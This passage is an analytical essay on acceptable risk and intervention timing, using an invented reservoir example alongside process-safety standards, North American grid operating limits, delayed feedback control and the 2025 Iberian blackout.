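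Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), defends judging a risk by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Judging it by the eventual losses would forbid air travel and most public works, because among millions of people someone is almost certain to die. The usual objection is that the same number of people die whether or not anyone can identify them in advance, so it seems odd that not knowing who they are should make the risk acceptable. Frick's approach could even reward an operator for not finding out who is vulnerable.

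Frick's side can answer that the operator can give everyone, including those who later die, the same reason: given what anyone could know, this was a good prospect for you. That reason is false for anyone whose risk was always much higher. If the ten likely victims are patients on home ventilators, the average risk of 1 in a million is nobody's actual risk, and the arrangement is unjustified even when judged beforehand. An operator who could easily identify those patients therefore can't rely on the average. The Treasury similarly warns against applying its value of a prevented death to a specific, known person.

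Hansson proposes taking the victim's standpoint through a method he calls hypothetical retrospection. Before deciding, the operator imagines each way things could turn out and asks whether the decision would still be defensible, given what was known at the time. At the reservoir, this means preparing to tell a flood survivor why the trip point was set where it was. "A lower setting would have caused too many false alarms" might be a good reason, if the operator had counted them.

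Under its scheme, HSE mostly judges risks in advance, by the risk to the most exposed household. The scheme doesn't account for whether that household shares in the benefits, so a risk can satisfy the limit and still fail Hansson's test.

### Limits that companies mistake for targets

A company can misuse even a well-justified risk limit. Stanley and colleagues distinguish a regulator's tolerability limit, which covers all the hazards a person or site faces, from a company's own target for a single accident. They find that companies confuse the two when working out how reliable a protective function must be. If ten possible accidents were each allowed the full yearly limit, their combined risk could be ten times that limit. Some companies also apply a limit for one person's risk to an accident that could kill many people, or forget their duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable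 (ALARP).

The consultants report that similar plants sometimes have targets that differ by a factor of ten or more, for no clear reason. One plant may be unsafe while another spends heavily on equipment it doesn't need.

Engineers need a numerical target because they can't specify a gate motor from a duty to be reasonable. Stanley and colleagues agree, and suggest dividing the allowed risk by ten to leave room for other accidents. The operator in the reservoir example did roughly this by choosing 1 in 100,000 for one hazard, a tenth of the public limit. Stanley and colleagues also want every company to record where its target came from.

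Their suggested targets also raise a question of fairness. For an accident that would kill ten people, they propose a maximum frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year at an existing plant and 1 in a million at a new one. Improving an old plant costs more, so a cost-benefit analyst may accept the difference. But people living near an old plant have just as strong a claim to protection, and the plant's age explains their higher risk without justifying it.

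### Who should decide, and what consent can mean

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI is escaping limits of this kind. They say that elected representatives, regulators and experts deliberated over the risks of nuclear power and other dangerous technologies, whereas AI companies and AI safety organisations now set their own tolerances, citing a race with China and speculative catastrophes. They write mainly about military AI, but warn that military standards can influence civilian ones. Following Starr, they hold that technical experts should estimate the risk and leave others to decide whether it is acceptable. When a developer does both, the people who gain from deployment also decide how many deaths are acceptable.

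The British limits were set less democratically than this suggests. A public inquiry asked for them, HSE's officials wrote them, and the public was consulted before the 1992 revision, but no statute contains the figures. The limits also apply to learned controllers. As Holmes explains, every employer must assess the risks from every hazard, so an operator has the same duties whether a person, a relay or a neural network moves the gates. For self-driving vehicles, Parliament wrote the comparison with human drivers into law. The argument is stronger where a company supplies a general-purpose model for a use that no public body has considered, and offers its own thresholds as proof of safety.

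There is a good case for separating the job of estimating a risk from the job of deciding whether to accept it. Engineers can estimate that a better gate motor would lower the risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 300,000, but their training doesn't equip them to decide whether the town should pay for it. A body that the public can remove or challenge should set the limit on acceptable risk, and the operator should have to show that its equipment and trip points meet that limit.

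The Treasury recommends involving the people exposed to a risk early, since they may care about things an expert estimate omits, such as whether the harm falls unfairly on one group. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) used deliberative research, which gives participants time to learn about a subject and discuss the trade-offs, in six workshops across three places. Support for the "careful and competent" standard was moderate and grew when participants understood that it was higher than the average driver's standard, though many found the phrase ambiguous. This is useful evidence about what the public would accept, but the participants cannot consent on behalf of everyone else exposed to the risk.

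People also disagree about how local the decision should be. In Britain, national authorities approve the safety of self-driving passenger vehicles, and local authorities then consent to the service. After the London Assembly's transport committee raised concerns about such services, techUK replied that local consent works best when it is aligned with the national framework. The difficulty is greater with a dam, because a whole region may use the water while one town faces the risk of flooding. A town with a veto could deny everyone else the water or keep an older, more dangerous control system in place, but if the town had no say, the region could put every hazard there. It would be reasonable for national law to set the maximum risk and for the town to have a strong voice in warnings, evacuation drills and how many unnecessary releases of water it will tolerate.

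Residents don't consent to the risk from public infrastructure as a patient consents to an operation, because they can't simply refuse it. A resident can move away, but that may mean losing her job and home, and the next occupant then faces the same risk. Leaving the electricity grid is harder still, since even a household with its own generator depends on hospitals, water pumps and traffic lights that use the public supply. As substitutes for consent, she can be given information about the risk, a share of the benefit, a way to challenge the decision, and somebody who is answerable if it goes wrong. The less able she is to avoid the hazard, the stricter the limit should be. This is a reason to protect the public more strictly than workers, who are paid for the job and can leave it.

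## How long may a dangerous condition last before something must act?

How long the water at the dam may keep rising depends on how far it is below the level that would cause harm and how fast it is rising. Engineers can usually estimate both.

IEC 61511, a standard for protective functions, defines *process safety time* as the period between a failure in the process or its ordinary control system and the hazardous event that follows if the protective function does not act. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, takes the same definition from IEC 61508 and adds that the protective system should respond fast enough even under worst-case conditions.

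By that definition, the time starts at the first failure. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) starts it at the trip point instead, because nobody may know when the first failure happened. (This text calls a SIF, or safety instrumented function, a protective function.) Engineers sometimes mix the two meanings. For example, *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) quotes the standard's definition but then calculates from the alarm setting.

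Suppose the reservoir's controller fails when the water is at 99.0 m. The level passes the trip point of 99.5 m an hour later and reaches the crest five hours after that, so process safety time is six hours by the standard's definition and five by Dearden's. An engineer who compared the two-hour response time with six hours would overestimate the margin, because the response doesn't start until the level passes the trip point. A learned controller's first failure might even date from its training, years before the storm, and a time measured from then would be useless. The available time avoids this problem because it starts at the trip point.

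### Turning a distance into a time

The basic formula is short:

available time = (harmful value − trip value) ÷ rate of change

For the reservoir, that is (102.0 − 99.5) ÷ 0.5, or five hours.

The harmful value is easy to find for a dam, because surveyors can measure the crest. For a pressure vessel, nobody knows exactly what pressure would make the steel fail, so Akintoye and Harrow use the highest pressure the design allows. This is normally lower than the pressure at which the vessel would fail, but a badly corroded vessel could fail below it.

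The rate of change is harder to estimate. For a liquid level, it is the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the surface area. If the reservoir had a surface of 2 square kilometres, another invented number, a rise of 0.5 m an hour would mean that it was taking in about 280 cubic metres a second more than it released. In reality, the reservoir widens as it fills, which slows the rise, while a strengthening storm speeds it up. Akintoye and Harrow therefore treat the formula as a first estimate and check it with a simulation of the process over time.

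The engineer also has to choose which storm to calculate for. With 2.5 m between the trip point and the crest and a response time of two hours, the dam survives any steady rise slower than 1.25 m an hour. The operator therefore has to state the storm along with the time limit. Five hours is the wrong figure to design for if the valley can produce a worse storm than the one assumed.

### Three faults on a xylene column

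Akintoye and Harrow, two engineers at the contractor Amec Foster Wheeler, applied the method to a tall distillation column in a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for polyester. They modelled the column with its pipes and shutdown valves, ran the model in its normal state and then introduced one disturbance at a time. The available time was how long the column took to go from the trip value to the limit.

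| Simulated fault | Normal value | Trip value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refrigerant valve closes, so gas leaving a compressor heats up | 62°C | 80°C | 120°C |
| A valve at the top of the column shuts, so pressure rises | 0.6 bar | 0.9 bar | 5.3 bar |
| The feed stops and a level gauge fails, so the bottom of the column drains | 33% full | 20% full | 5% full |

The pressures are above atmospheric pressure. The engineers assumed that vapour would break through into the liquid outlet if the level fell below the 5% limit in the last row.

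EEMUA's guide to alarm systems recommends that an operator have at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond if a safety alarm is to count as protection. The available time was well below that in all three simulations, although the margins look large. The pressure limit, for example, is almost six times the trip value, but to leave the operator 20 minutes, the pressure could rise by no more than 0.22 bar a minute on average, and in the simulation it rose faster. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that none of the three alarms could count as a protection layer.

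The plant can keep the alarms, which the study ranks by urgency, but it can't count them as reducing risk in its calculations. At the reservoir, an alarm that left the operator too little time would also lose its credit for a tenfold risk reduction, and the equipment would have to provide that reduction instead.

These results are simulated for one plant, and the limits are design limits, so the real equipment might have lasted longer. The engineers also assumed sudden, complete faults, such as a valve that shuts fully, and a partial blockage would develop more slowly. The alarms are still inadequate as a protection layer, because such a layer has to work in the severe case too.

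Having enough time to act also doesn't help if nothing detects that the process has passed the trip point. Akintoye and Harrow describe the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England, where a level gauge on a petrol tank failed and its high-level alarm never sounded. An independent switch should then have stopped the flow, but it also failed, and the tank overflowed.

### Why half the available time?

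The response time has to be shorter than the available time, and engineers commonly use the rule of thumb that it should be less than half. The reservoir meets this rule because its two-hour response is 40% of the five hours available. If the water rises 0.5 m an hour, the highest trip point the rule allows would be 100.0 m, when the water is four hours from the crest.

Dearden sees the other half as an allowance for equipment that slows down with age. Deposits on a temperature probe can make it slower to register a change, for example, or a valve that used to close in ten seconds can begin to stick. Engineers account for sudden random failures separately, through the probability of failure on demand.

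If a protective function responds in half the available time when the equipment is new, its response time can double before it becomes too slow. Doubling over ten years means slowing by about 7% a year if the increases compound, or by 10% of the original time each year if they don't. Dearden calls these rates disconcertingly high. Anyone who expects a protective function to deteriorate that fast should question its design rather than rely on a margin.

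The rule also allows different rates of slowing depending on how often staff restore the equipment to new condition. If they restore it every five years, the equipment can slow by 14% a year, compounded, but if they restore it every 20 years, it can slow by only 3.5% a year. An engineer who applies the rule without asking about maintenance doesn't know how much slowing per year it allows.

Dearden proposes estimating the slowing of each part separately:

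aged response of sensor + logic + valve or motor < available time − delay from an inaccurate trip setting

When better data are lacking, he suggests assuming growth of 0.5% a year for electronics and electrical switches, 2% for sensors and valves in clean conditions, and 7% compound or 10% linear where deposits or corrosion are likely. Staff should replace these figures with measurements, perhaps testing after three months, then six, then twelve.

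Machinery accounts for only part of the response at the reservoir. If the time the gates take rose each year by 10% of the original 30 minutes, it would reach 60 minutes after ten years, and the whole response would take two and a half hours. A gauge that read 5 cm low would use up another six minutes. There would still be more than two hours to spare. But the largest part of the response is the 60 minutes for warning people downstream, which no allowance for sticky valves covers. If the town grew and warnings took two hours, the response would take three hours, and the dam would fail the half-time rule even if the gates worked perfectly.

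The criticism of the half-time rule is convincing, but Dearden's replacement can leave little room for error in the estimate of available time. For electrical equipment that slows by 0.5% a year over a ten-year life, his figures would allow a response that takes 95% of the available time, or 4 hours 45 minutes at the reservoir. A storm only a quarter stronger than expected, raising the water 0.625 m an hour, would cut the available time to four hours, and the dam would overtop before the response was complete. His method works if the available time already represents the worst case, as EEMUA's note requires. If it is only a typical value, the crude half-time rule gives some protection against a bad estimate, although Dearden interprets its margin differently.

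### Thirty minutes on the North American grid

Power grid operators limit the flow over certain groups of lines so that the rest of the grid can survive the sudden loss of one line or generator. Exceeding the limit may cause no harm, but if a line fails while the flow is too high, its power shifts onto neighbouring lines, which can overload and disconnect in turn until a whole region loses power.

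The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States. They call the most serious of these limits *interconnection reliability operating limits*. Each has a maximum violation time, which can't exceed 30 minutes. FERC's *Order on Rehearing and Clarification* (2008) quotes the definition of this maximum as the longest that operators can violate the limit before the risk "becomes greater than acceptable".

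The reservoir formula can't produce the 30-minute maximum, because there is no known moment when harm will occur. The longer the grid is unable to withstand a fault, the greater the chance that one happens during that time. Suppose the critical fault on some group of lines happens at random, once a year on average. The chance that it happens in a given half-hour is about 1 in 17,500. Turning that into a time limit would require deciding what chance of a blackout is acceptable, and the definition gives no figure. Engineers use their judgement to set the limit, up to 30 minutes, and that maximum can't be derived from a tolerable level of risk.

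#### Does the rule permit routine exceedance?

The standard could be read in two ways. Under the first, operators could exceed a limit during normal operation if they corrected this within 30 minutes. Under the second, they could exceed it only after a *contingency*, the loss of a line or generator, and then had up to 30 minutes to restore a secure state. FERC pointed out in 2007 that the grid can be one fault away from cascading failure under the first reading, but is two faults away under the second. It ordered NERC to survey actual practice for a year before anyone chose between them.

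Later that year FERC accepted the definition of the time limit "with the understanding" that operators could exceed a limit only after a contingency. NERC agreed, but the ISO/RTO Council, which represents the large grid operators, disagreed and asked FERC in January 2008 to clarify or reconsider.

The council's members argued that they couldn't always stay within the limits because the weather changes, demand climbs faster than forecast in the morning and evening, and neighbouring grids alter how much power they send. None of these counts as a contingency. A ban would force operators to run every line further below its limit, which would leave less capacity for trade and raise congestion costs. The council claimed that customers would get no extra reliability. It also argued that FERC could approve a standard or send it back, but could not rewrite one by reinterpreting a definition.

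FERC granted the clarification in June 2008. It said the stricter practice "may be appropriate", since it would help the grid withstand its largest single contingency. But until FERC acted on the survey, exceeding a limit in normal operation was not a violation if operators corrected it within 30 minutes.

NERC (2008) filed the survey results that October. The regional control centres that oversee the American grid had reported 105 exceedances in a year:

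| | No contingency | After a contingency |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 76 | 29 |
| Average duration | 3 min 27 s | 9 min 25 s |
| Longest duration | 15 min 35 s | 29 min 46 s |
| Average peak above the limit | 20 MW | 131 MW |
| Highest peak above the limit | 211 MW | 542 MW |

The figures support the operators on one point, that flows drifted over the limits in ordinary conditions and staff usually brought them back within a few minutes. In 68% of the cases without a contingency, the control centre had also built a safety margin into its limit, so the flow may not have reached a dangerous level. But a 16-minute limit would have been long enough for every case of ordinary drift in the survey. The full 30 minutes could have been reserved for the aftermath of a fault, where the longest case ended 14 seconds before the deadline.

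The council's claim that a ban would add nothing to reliability is harder to accept. Based on the averages, the 76 cases of drift lasted about 4.4 hours in total. If they had all occurred on one group of lines with one critical fault a year, the chance of a fault during those hours would have been about 1 in 2,000. That is small, but 76 exceedances of 30 minutes each would have raised it to about 1 in 230 while still complying with the time limit. The standard required operators to act "without delay", but it applied the 30-minute limit to each exceedance separately and set no limit on the yearly total.

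The estimate also assumes that faults are as likely during an exceedance as at any other time, which is doubtful. The council named changing weather as one cause of drift. In NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025), weather other than lightning is the most frequent listed cause of automatic transmission outages, causing roughly one event every six or seven hours across North America. A storm could therefore both push a flow over its limit and bring down the next line.

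A second kind of limit can cap the total time a system spends out of bounds. PJM runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, and its *July 2026 Operations Summary* (2026) sets a target of keeping supply and demand balanced within bounds for 99% of the minutes in each day and month. In July, the monthly target allowed about 7.4 hours outside the bounds. NERC separately limits how long each recovery may take. Neither limit could replace the other, because a single 7.4-hour lapse would meet the monthly target, and many short lapses could satisfy the recovery limit while adding up to days.

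#### What happened to the rule afterwards

In March 2011, FERC approved new standards in an order published in the Federal Register as *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Interconnection Reliability Operating Limits* (2011). The order mentioned the survey but didn't settle whether routine exceedance was allowed. It required the control centres to assess their whole area at least once every 30 minutes. If an exceedance began just after one assessment, the next might not detect it for half an hour, so the control centres also needed another means of detection. The standards also require them to monitor the grid in real time.

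According to NERC's *Methods for Establishing IROLs* (2018), a voluntary guideline, FERC also warned in 2007 against relying on the usual procedure for cutting back power trades between regions. The procedure typically takes longer than 30 minutes, so it fails the same test as the alarms on the xylene column. To get back under a limit in time, operators may have to disconnect customers deliberately, as a last resort. Once back under the limit, they can use the procedure to stay there.

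The guideline's drafters proposed a shorter definition of the time limit that kept the 30 minutes but dropped the words about acceptable risk. The proposal, which was not approved, would have made the rule easier to enforce because nobody would have to argue about what "acceptable" means. But without the reference to risk, an engineer would have less reason to ask whether a particular group of lines needs a limit of 10 minutes.

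Some control centres had already set different limits for different dangers. In the 2008 survey, centres in the western United States allowed 20 minutes to restore a known safe state when the danger was instability, meaning that generators might fall out of step with each other, and 30 minutes when it was overheating. An overloaded line heats up and sags over minutes, so operators have some time to reduce the current.

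According to NERC's 2025 report, neither the western grid nor the Texas grid exceeded an interconnection limit in 2024. But breaches of less serious limits are also worth timing. According to the 2018 guideline, FERC observed that the blackouts of 2003 and 2011 both began when flows exceeded lesser operating limits, outside the special 30-minute rule. A minor overload can grow into a regional danger, and by then part of the time available to act has passed.

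### Time limits in current standards and guidance

Some grid faults leave far less time than half an hour. When a large power station disconnects, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls within seconds. Texas RE, which oversees reliability standards in Texas, divides the recovery into periods. Automatic equipment has to stop the fall almost at once, and operators then have minutes to restore the balance between supply and demand.

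Every row below except the last gives the maximum time a grid may take to recover. The last row gives the minimum time a process must leave an operator to respond for an alarm to count as protection.

| Condition | Time limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The Texas grid suddenly loses 2,750 MW of generation | The fall in frequency must stop at or above 59.3 Hz in a period of about 6 seconds | Texas RE |
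| A grid area suddenly loses a large source of power | 15 minutes to restore the balance | Texas RE |
| The western US grid enters an unplanned state that threatens stability | 20 minutes to return to a known safe state | NERC |
| The western US grid enters an unplanned state that threatens to overheat lines | 30 minutes to return to a known safe state | NERC |
| A flow exceeds an interconnection reliability operating limit | 30 minutes at most, or less if the engineers set a shorter limit | FERC |
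| A process plant relies on an operator to answer a safety alarm | At least 20 to 30 minutes for the operator's response | Akintoye and Harrow |

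## How much earlier must one intervene when the correction takes time to work?

A limit of 30 minutes is generous if the correction takes five minutes to work and useless if it takes forty. The trip point has to leave room for whatever the hazard does before the correction takes effect. For a steady rise, that is a subtraction:

latest trip point = harmful value − rate of rise × response time − margin for error

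At the reservoir, the water rises 1.0 m during the two-hour response, so with no margin the latest trip point is 101.0 m, which is also the point of no return. The half-time rule lowers the trip point to 100.0 m, which effectively adds a margin of 1.0 m.

An operator who knows the likely errors can calculate the margin from them instead. Suppose the storm may be a quarter stronger than expected, the response may take half an hour longer, and the gauge may read 5 cm low. The water could then rise 0.625 m an hour for two and a half hours, or 1.56 m. With the gauge error included, the latest trip point would be about 100.4 m. The stronger storm or the slower response alone would add 25 cm to the rise, but together they would add 56 cm because the water would also rise faster during the extra half hour. Adding up separate allowances would therefore make the margin too small.

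The trip point can also depend on the measured rate of rise. Staff would intervene when the present level plus two hours' rise reaches the crest minus the margin. Ignoring the margin, the trip point would be 101.0 m in the example storm and 100.0 m if the water rises 1 m an hour. Above 1.25 m an hour, even a trip point at the top of the normal range is too late, so the operator would have to act on a weather forecast or shorten the response. Warning the town before the storm arrived would shorten the response to one hour, and the latest trip point at 1.25 m an hour would then be 100.75 m.

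Measuring the rate takes time, though. If each gauge reading may be 2 cm out, a rate calculated from two readings 15 minutes apart could be wrong by 16 cm an hour, which adds up to 32 cm over the two-hour response. Readings an hour apart cut that error to 8 cm, but they give an average over the past hour, which is too low if the storm is strengthening.

### When the danger grows exponentially

Some dangers grow faster the larger they are. On a power grid with too little damping, for example, each swing of an oscillation can be larger than the last by the same factor. The allowance for delay is then a division:

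latest trip point = harmful value ÷ 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

If a quantity doubles every 30 minutes and the correction takes two hours to work, the quantity doubles four times in the meantime. Intervention must therefore start at one sixteenth of the harmful value.

| Response time | Doublings | Latest trip point, as a share of the harmful value |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 hour | 2 | 1/4 |
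| 2 hours | 4 | 1/16 |
| 3 hours | 6 | 1/64 |
| 4 hours | 8 | 1/256 |

Each extra half hour of response time here halves the trip point, rather than lowering it by a fixed 25 cm as at the reservoir. For a two-hour response, the half-time rule would require four hours between the trip point and the harm, so the response would have to start at 1/256 of the harmful value.

An error in the growth rate also does more harm when the correction takes time. If the quantity really doubles every 20 minutes, an operator who intervenes at one sixteenth of the harmful value has 80 minutes before the quantity reaches that value, instead of two hours. By the time the correction works, the quantity has reached four times the harmful value.

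At 1/16, a gauge shows about 6% of the harmful value, and an observer could easily think no action was needed. At 1/256, the signal may be no larger than the noise in the readings, so a trip point that low would cause many needless interventions. In that case the operator needs a faster correction, an alarm that responds to growth rather than size, or a rule that keeps the system out of conditions where the growth can start.

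### Why delay makes a controller overcorrect

So far, the correction has been a single action that stops the rise. A controller that keeps adjusting has the further problem that each adjustment responds to old information. Suppose the reservoir's fallback is designed to hold the water at a target level by correcting in proportion to the error. Its *gain* is the rate of correction divided by the size of the error. With a gain of 0.5 per hour, if the water is 1 m too high, the fallback sets the gates to lower it by 0.5 m per hour.

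If that adjustment takes two hours, the gates are always responding to the level two hours ago. When the water gets back to the target, they are still set for a reservoir that is too full, so the level keeps falling past the target. The fallback then closes the gates too far for the same reason. The equation is:

rate of change of the error now = − gain × error one delay ago

The delay here is the whole two-hour response time, not just the dead time, because an old reading delays the correction just as a slow motor does.

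Whether the level settles depends on the gain multiplied by the delay. *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions* (2014) derives two limits for this product, 1/e (about 0.37) and π/2 (about 1.57). Up to 1/e, the error can die away without overshooting. According to *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020), between the two limits the level swings around the target but the swings shrink, and above π/2 they grow without limit. With a delay of two hours, the limits correspond to gains of 0.184 and 0.785 per hour.

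The table shows the equation's results for a reservoir that has been steady at 1 m above the target. Time starts when the first correction takes effect.

| Gain per hour | Gain × delay | What happens to the level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.184 | 0.37 | It returns smoothly and is still 16 cm too high after 6 hours |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | It falls to 50 cm below the target after 4 hours, then settles in shrinking swings |
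| 0.785 | 1.57 | It settles into a steady swing that repeats every 8 hours |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | It is 1.5 m too low after 3 hours and 2.1 m too high before the end of the seventh |

Real gates can open only so far, which would eventually stop the swings from growing, but possibly not before the dam overtopped.

The upper limit on the gain is the value at which a swing neither grows nor shrinks. Such a swing is a sine wave, whose rate of change is a quarter of a cycle out of step with its size, so the equation holds only if the delay is a quarter of the cycle. *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) derives the same period, four times the delay, from a model of how roots steer as they grow. A sine wave with period T has a highest rate of change of 2π/T times its greatest size, so setting T to four delays makes the gain equal to π/2 divided by the delay.

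For the lower limit, suppose the error shrinks smoothly as e^(−st), where t is time and s is the rate of decay. Substituting this into the equation gives:

gain × delay = y × e^(−y), where y = s × delay

The right-hand side has a maximum of 1/e, at y = 1. If the gain times the delay is larger than 1/e, no smooth decay satisfies the equation, so the level oscillates.

Engineers can always avoid oscillation by lowering the gain, but the controller may then be too weak to handle a storm. Suppose the target level is 99.5 m and a storm raises the water by 0.5 m an hour. The level stops rising only when the correction cancels the storm, which happens at an error of 0.5 divided by the gain. With a gain of 0.184, which avoids oscillation, that error is 2.7 m, so the dam would overtop after just under eight hours. With a gain of 0.5, the water would peak at 101.0 m and settle at 100.5 m without overtopping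 the dam, but the town would experience swings in the flow.

### Predict, count what is already on its way, and correct in stages

A better fix is for the controller to respond to the level predicted for when the correction takes effect. If the prediction is exact, the delay no longer destabilises the controller, and the engineer can use a higher gain. The first correction still takes two hours to work, so an early trip point is still needed.

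The prediction must include every correction that staff have ordered but that hasn't yet taken effect. Suppose the water is at 100.8 m and rising 0.5 m an hour, and staff will open the gates further if they expect it to pass 101.5 m within two hours. An hour ago they ordered an opening that will slow the rise to 0.1 m an hour, starting an hour from now. If they forget that order, they will predict 101.8 m and release more water towards the town, when the correct prediction is 101.4 m and they should wait. A log of pending orders next to the gauge would help prevent this mistake.

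When nobody trusts the prediction, staff can correct in stages and check the effect of each stage before ordering the next, but this takes longer. Suppose a first opening halves the rise to 0.25 m an hour, a second stops it, and each takes two hours. The water rises 1.0 m during the first stage and 0.5 m during the second, so staff must begin by 100.5 m, half a metre lower than for a single correction. If one warning covers both releases, the second stage takes only an hour and staff can wait until 100.75 m.

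*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), describes waiting between switching actions as common practice on power grids. Loads and local transformers take time to adjust, so the full effect of an action doesn't show at once. The programs that warn operators about the next possible failure also tend to run only every 5, 10 or 15 minutes, so several quick actions can move the grid into a dangerous state before any program has examined it. EPRI accepts that operators may have no choice but to act quickly in an emergency.

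### Safety filters that allow for the delay

A *safety filter* is a program between a controller and the equipment that changes only the commands that would lead to an unsafe state. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a number that is positive while the system is safe and falls to zero at the safety limit. For the reservoir, this could be the distance between the water and the crest. The filter limits how fast that distance may shrink, for example to half of the remaining distance per hour. The water may then rise at 0.5 m an hour when 1 m is left, but only 0.1 m an hour when 0.2 m is left. If the gates responded instantly, the water would rise more and more slowly as it approached the crest and never reach it.

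With a two-hour delay, the same filter fails. In the example storm, it first intervenes when the water reaches 101.0 m, and by the time the gates take effect, the water is already at the crest. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) describes how delay makes controllers respond too late and then overcorrect.

The usual fix is to apply the filter to the predicted state. In the storm, the level predicted for two hours ahead reaches 101.0 m when the actual level is 100.0 m, so the filter starts to act at 100.0 m instead of 101.0 m. *Input-to-State Safety with Input Delay in Longitudinal Vehicle Control* (2022) cites a version that Mrdjan Jankovic worked out for linear systems, whose responses are proportional to their inputs. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (Molnar, Ames, Orosz and colleagues, 2021) gives a method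 for adapting an existing filter for a system without delay to one with delay. The filter has to store past commands because it needs them to predict the state.

Their proof assumes that commands already sent will keep the system safe throughout the first delay. In the example storm at the reservoir, an operator who switched the filter on at 101.2 m would get no protection, because the water would pass the crest before the filter's first command took effect. So the operator must switch the filter on by the time the water reaches 101.0 m, the same limit as before.

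The proof also assumes an accurate prediction. If the prediction is wrong, Molnar and colleagues can guarantee only that the system stays within a somewhat larger region, which may extend beyond the safe one. An engineer could allow for this by setting the filter's limit below the crest, but would need to know how wrong the prediction might be, and a two-hour prediction for a reservoir depends on rain that hasn't fallen yet. *Input-to-State Safety with Input Delay in Longitudinal Vehicle Control* adds protection against disturbances to the commands and leaves delays within the process to future work.

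A filter can also command something the equipment can't do, such as opening a gate wider than fully open. Kiss and colleagues derive a condition under which the filter can respect both the safety limit and the equipment's limits despite the delay. They also include an adjustable margin for prediction errors, such as those caused by an uncertain delay. They test the filter on adaptive cruise control, in which a car keeps its distance from the one in front. The mathematics should carry over to slower systems, but predictions for a car cover a much shorter time than predictions for a reservoir, and the test doesn't show how the filter would perform over two hours of bad weather.

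### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, half an hour after grid operators had begun to correct a different problem. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, attributes the blackout to interacting factors and calls it the most severe in Europe for over 20 years. None of the causes it lists involves a learned controller, so this was not an AI failure. But the corrections were slow and had side effects, and the final collapse was too fast for anyone to correct.

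Excessively high voltage caused the collapse. Voltage on a grid depends largely on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. To lower it, operators can connect *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power. In Spain, operators connected them manually.

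The first problem was swings in power and voltage, which began at 12:03, with a second set at 12:19. According to *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish operator Red Eléctrica's own account, staff responded by connecting extra 400 kV lines, cutting planned exports to France from 2,300 to 1,000 MW in two steps and those to Portugal from 2,545 to 2,000 MW, and switching a direct-current link with France to a fixed flow. The swings had pulled the voltage down, so staff also disconnected shunt reactors to raise it.

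The oscillations stopped, but nearly all of these actions pushed the voltage up. Smaller exports reduced the flow on the lines. Most of the cut in generation came from solar plants in the south, which absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less as they produced less.

| Correction | Time to take effect | Side effect or result |
|---|---|---|
| Connect extra 400 kV lines | Immediate | Raised the voltage |
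| Cut exports | Gradual, from 12:22 for France and 12:27 for Portugal | Raised the voltage as the flows fell |
| Disconnect shunt reactors | Within the minutes of each oscillation | Left fewer reactors to absorb reactive power later |
| Reconnect shunt reactors | Manual, from 12:22 | Helped until 12:32, but many were still disconnected |
| Start a gas power station in the south | 1 hour 30 minutes, due at 14:00 | The blackout came first |
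| Shed load automatically | Seconds, once the frequency fell | Did not stop the collapse |

By 12:32 the voltage was rising quickly. ENTSO-E's slides on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), report that about 58% of shunt reactor capacity was in use at that moment. Staff could not connect the rest by hand in time. At 12:32:57, generators near Granada producing 355 MW disconnected. Another 727 MW followed near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across several provinces a second later. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and disconnected more generators. At 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe's, and within five seconds it had collapsed.

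#### Was there any trip point that would have worked?

Spain allowed the voltage on its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, while most of Europe used an upper limit of 420 kV. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, and some disconnected at lower voltages because of wrong settings. An operator who waited for the official limit before intervening therefore left little or no time for the correction to work before generators could start disconnecting.

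A lower limit would have helped, but perhaps not enough for manual switching. The voltage had settled below 420 kV by 12:32. Modern Power Systems reports that it was 435.4 kV when the first Badajoz substation disconnected 76 seconds later, though the loss of generation may already have affected that reading. This suggests an average rise of at least 12 kV a minute. If connecting a reactor by hand took five minutes (an assumed figure), staff would have had to start 60 kV below the danger level, at 375 kV, which is the bottom of the normal range. The estimate is rough because voltages differed from place to place, but it suggests that no reasonable voltage alarm would have left enough time for manual switching once the final rise began.

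The expert panel recommends automatic control of shunt reactors, which removes most of the delay. France already has it for about half of its comparable equipment, according to EPRI. In Sweden in 2022, a seven-second fault set off 35 automatic switching actions that helped prevent a collapse. The panel also wants operators to keep fast-acting reserves and set alarms for rapid voltage rises, Enlit reports. Such an alarm could sound while the voltage itself still looked normal.

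To have the gas power station running by 12:32, staff would have had to order it at about 11:00. They saw the need for more generation with voltage control about an hour and a half too late for that plant. Red Eléctrica says nothing significant happened before noon and that nothing could have predicted what followed. EPRI disagrees. It estimates that the grid's damping was already at or below 1% during oscillations around 11:02 and 11:23, when 5% is a common minimum, and notes that high voltage had disconnected some customers at about 10:30. It also asks why the operators did not use hydroelectric plants, which start faster. Neither account is disinterested, since Red Eléctrica was judging its own decisions and two Spanish utilities, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review.

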